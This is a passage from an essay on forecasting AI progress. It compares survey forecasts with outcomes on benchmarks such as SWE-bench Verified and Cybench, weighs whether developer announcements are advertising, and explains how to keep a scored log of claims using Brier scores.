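The same announcement led people to overestimate progress on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults. OpenAI reported 71.7 percent for o3. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88 percent, but the actual result was 80.9 percent.

Binksmith and colleagues refused to count the 71.7 percent as a record because it came from the best of five attempts. A programmer fixing a fault at work can't submit five repairs to a hidden test and keep the one that passes. The best single-attempt score in December 2024 was 62 percent. A forecaster who started there and expected the same 16-point rise, from 71.7 to 88, would have predicted 78 percent, which was 3 points too low instead of 7 points too high. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way, and some started from an older figure of 55 percent.

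Flawed problems in the benchmark may also have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed, but OpenAI's later audit points to a higher share. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found a similar overshoot in AI 2027, the group's own detailed scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

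Survey respondents could add an 80 percent interval, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
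| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The seven shares in the last column average 77 percent, close to the 80 percent expected of well-calibrated intervals. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because only about a third of respondents gave intervals and there were only seven outcomes. The OSWorld figure may also predate Epoch AI's correction of that result.

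The worst forecast was for revenue. The three companies' total annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure shown to respondents, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and 3.4 times the correct one would have been $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40 percent of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year.

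The question's background text included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which implied a higher annualised rate by December. Discounting that projection as hype would have made a respondent's forecast even less accurate. The respondents were unusually likely to expect rapid AI progress, yet they still forecast too little revenue. They also expected three times as much public concern about technology as Gallup's polls found, so their optimism about AI did not bias every forecast in the same direction.

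### Whether to treat a release as advertising

Some critics argue that forecasters should read every model release as advertising. A release follows billions of dollars of spending and helps the company attract customers and investors, so it is unlikely to give a balanced account of the model's weaknesses. They accept that much of what companies report is true, but object when commentators repeat a figure such as Claude Mythos Preview's 72 percent success rate against Firefox without adding that the rate fell to 4.4 percent once Anthropic excluded two flaws. They also suggest that Anthropic might have published its warnings about Mythos to build interest in a model that wasn't ready, ahead of selling shares to the public.

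Their opponents reply that developers also publish findings that make them look bad. Companies rarely try to sell a product by telling business customers that it may be extremely dangerous. Developers have also admitted mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find, such as accidentally training on a model's written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less accurate record of what the model is doing. The opponents also say that the sceptics apply stricter standards to optimistic evidence than to their own. Prominent researchers have announced fundamental limits of language models since the models first appeared, and those announcements have a poor record too.

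Much of this dispute is about what a developer would publish if its claim were false. If it would publish the same flattering figure either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change. The advertising argument therefore justifies ignoring a boast, but not lowering a forecast because of it. Lowering the forecast would require believing that companies with working systems boast less than companies without them.

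An admission deserves more weight if it has no advertising value. A warning that a model is dangerous could help sales because it also suggests to customers that the model is powerful. An admission of a training mistake has no such benefit, although the company may hope that seeming honest will protect the credibility of its next announcement. The critics are right about the commentators who left out the 4.4 percent. But Anthropic published that figure in the same report as the 72 percent, so it is weak support for the view that Anthropic publishes only advertising.

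Sceptics and enthusiasts could apply equal standards by saying in advance what would change their minds. A sceptic who thinks an agent has only memorised its test could name a score on new tasks that would show otherwise, and an enthusiast could name a score that would count as failure. In the AI Digest survey, people's general views of AI were little help in predicting how well they would forecast benchmarks. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions, on average, than those who expected this later, but a gap that size could easily be chance.

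### Which way forecasters have erred

Outside that survey, experienced forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

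| AI outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions from many school and university subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Their errors on AI therefore don't come from a general reluctance to believe in new technology, and a forecaster can't correct those errors by being more optimistic about everything.

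Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, most of these forecasters did worse than a formula that extended the current trend, and even worse than one that assumed no change. This is partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but still did not beat the trend. This is a good reason to start a benchmark forecast from the trend and then ask how far an announcement should move it.

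The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts that makes forecasts every month. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

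A reader's comment on that post makes the jump look smaller. GPT-5.2's 33 percent on the hard section means it solved 5 of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added about two problems to what AI could already do. With so few problems, 33 percent is compatible with a long-run rate from about 12 to 62 percent. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question will resolve at 33 percent or higher.

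Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, at an 80 percent success rate instead of the usual 50. The record at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the experts were still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left.

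These misses are all on benchmark scores, mostly over a few months or years. They are a reason to raise short-term forecasts of scores, but they don't show how far to move a forecast about jobs or about AGI in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' views about long-term risks.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the conclusion, though he also criticizes his own forecasts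 for being too slow.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the famous predictions look much worse. By September it had graded five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90 percent of code by then. The site deliberately logs the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and one success in five is compatible with almost any long-run success rate. The site also counts predictions that come true late as misses. In 2026 Google put AI's share of its new code at 75 percent, so Amodei's prediction looks too early rather than absurd, and it might count as nearly right on Todd's scale.

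### Keeping a log of claims

A forecaster can find out which way they err by writing down each claim before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry needs the date, the exact claim and its deadline, who made the claim, its type, the discount and the reason for it, the forecast, and later the outcome. The claims and outcomes in this example are real, but the forecasts are invented.

| Claim | Source and type | Discount and reason | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
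|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will launch o3-mini by early February 2025 | OpenAI, release date | Small: the date was specific and close | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| The released o3 will score at least 25% on FrontierMath in an outside test | OpenAI, launch-day score | Large: no outsider had run the test | 40% | False | 0.16 |
| A Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | Tesla, promised capability | Large: the company had shown only one route | 50% | False | 0.25 |

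The Brier score is a standard measure of a forecast's error:

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast as a number from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The three forecasts above average 0.15.

The Brier score measures the size of the errors but not their direction. To find the direction, the forecaster compares the average forecast in a group of claims with the share that came true. Suppose a forecaster gave 20 of one developer's release dates an average 60 percent chance of being met, and 9 of the products arrived on time. The forecasts were 15 points too high on average. Luck could easily produce a gap that large with 20 claims, but would be unlikely to with 80.

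Splitting the log too finely leaves too few entries in each group to be useful. With five developers and four types of claim, 100 entries average only five per group. It is better to compare types of claim first, then developers, and to correct for only part of a gap while the group is small.

For claims about scores, the log should record each forecast's signed error in points, since an average can hide errors in opposite directions. On the four benchmarks that the AI Digest survey scored in percent, the median forecast was on average 6.6 points too low. But it was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 too low on Cybench, so adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse. Good forecasters make such errors too. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth of 413 on the survey's leaderboard, but he did worst relative to other forecasters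 on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress. Two of his colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, did worst on RE-Bench for the same reason.

The log also has to include claims that nobody remembers later. A forecaster who records only the announcements that drew wide attention will collect spectacular successes and failures but learn little about ordinary ones. One solution is to log every checkable claim in a launch post on the day it appears, including those the forecaster doesn't believe. A claim that comes true after the forecaster gave it a 5 percent chance is as informative as one that fails after they gave it 95 percent.

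Once the log has enough entries, the forecaster can replace the invented inputs in the accounting example with real figures. Suppose 30 of 100 logged claims came true, and a polished video accompanied 27 of those 30 and 42 of the 70 false ones. The starting probability is then 30 percent, and the ratio for a video is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The forecaster should recalculate these figures regularly and give recent entries more weight, because developers change what they publish. For example, if a company starts letting outsiders test its models before launch, its old record will be a poor guide to its next score.
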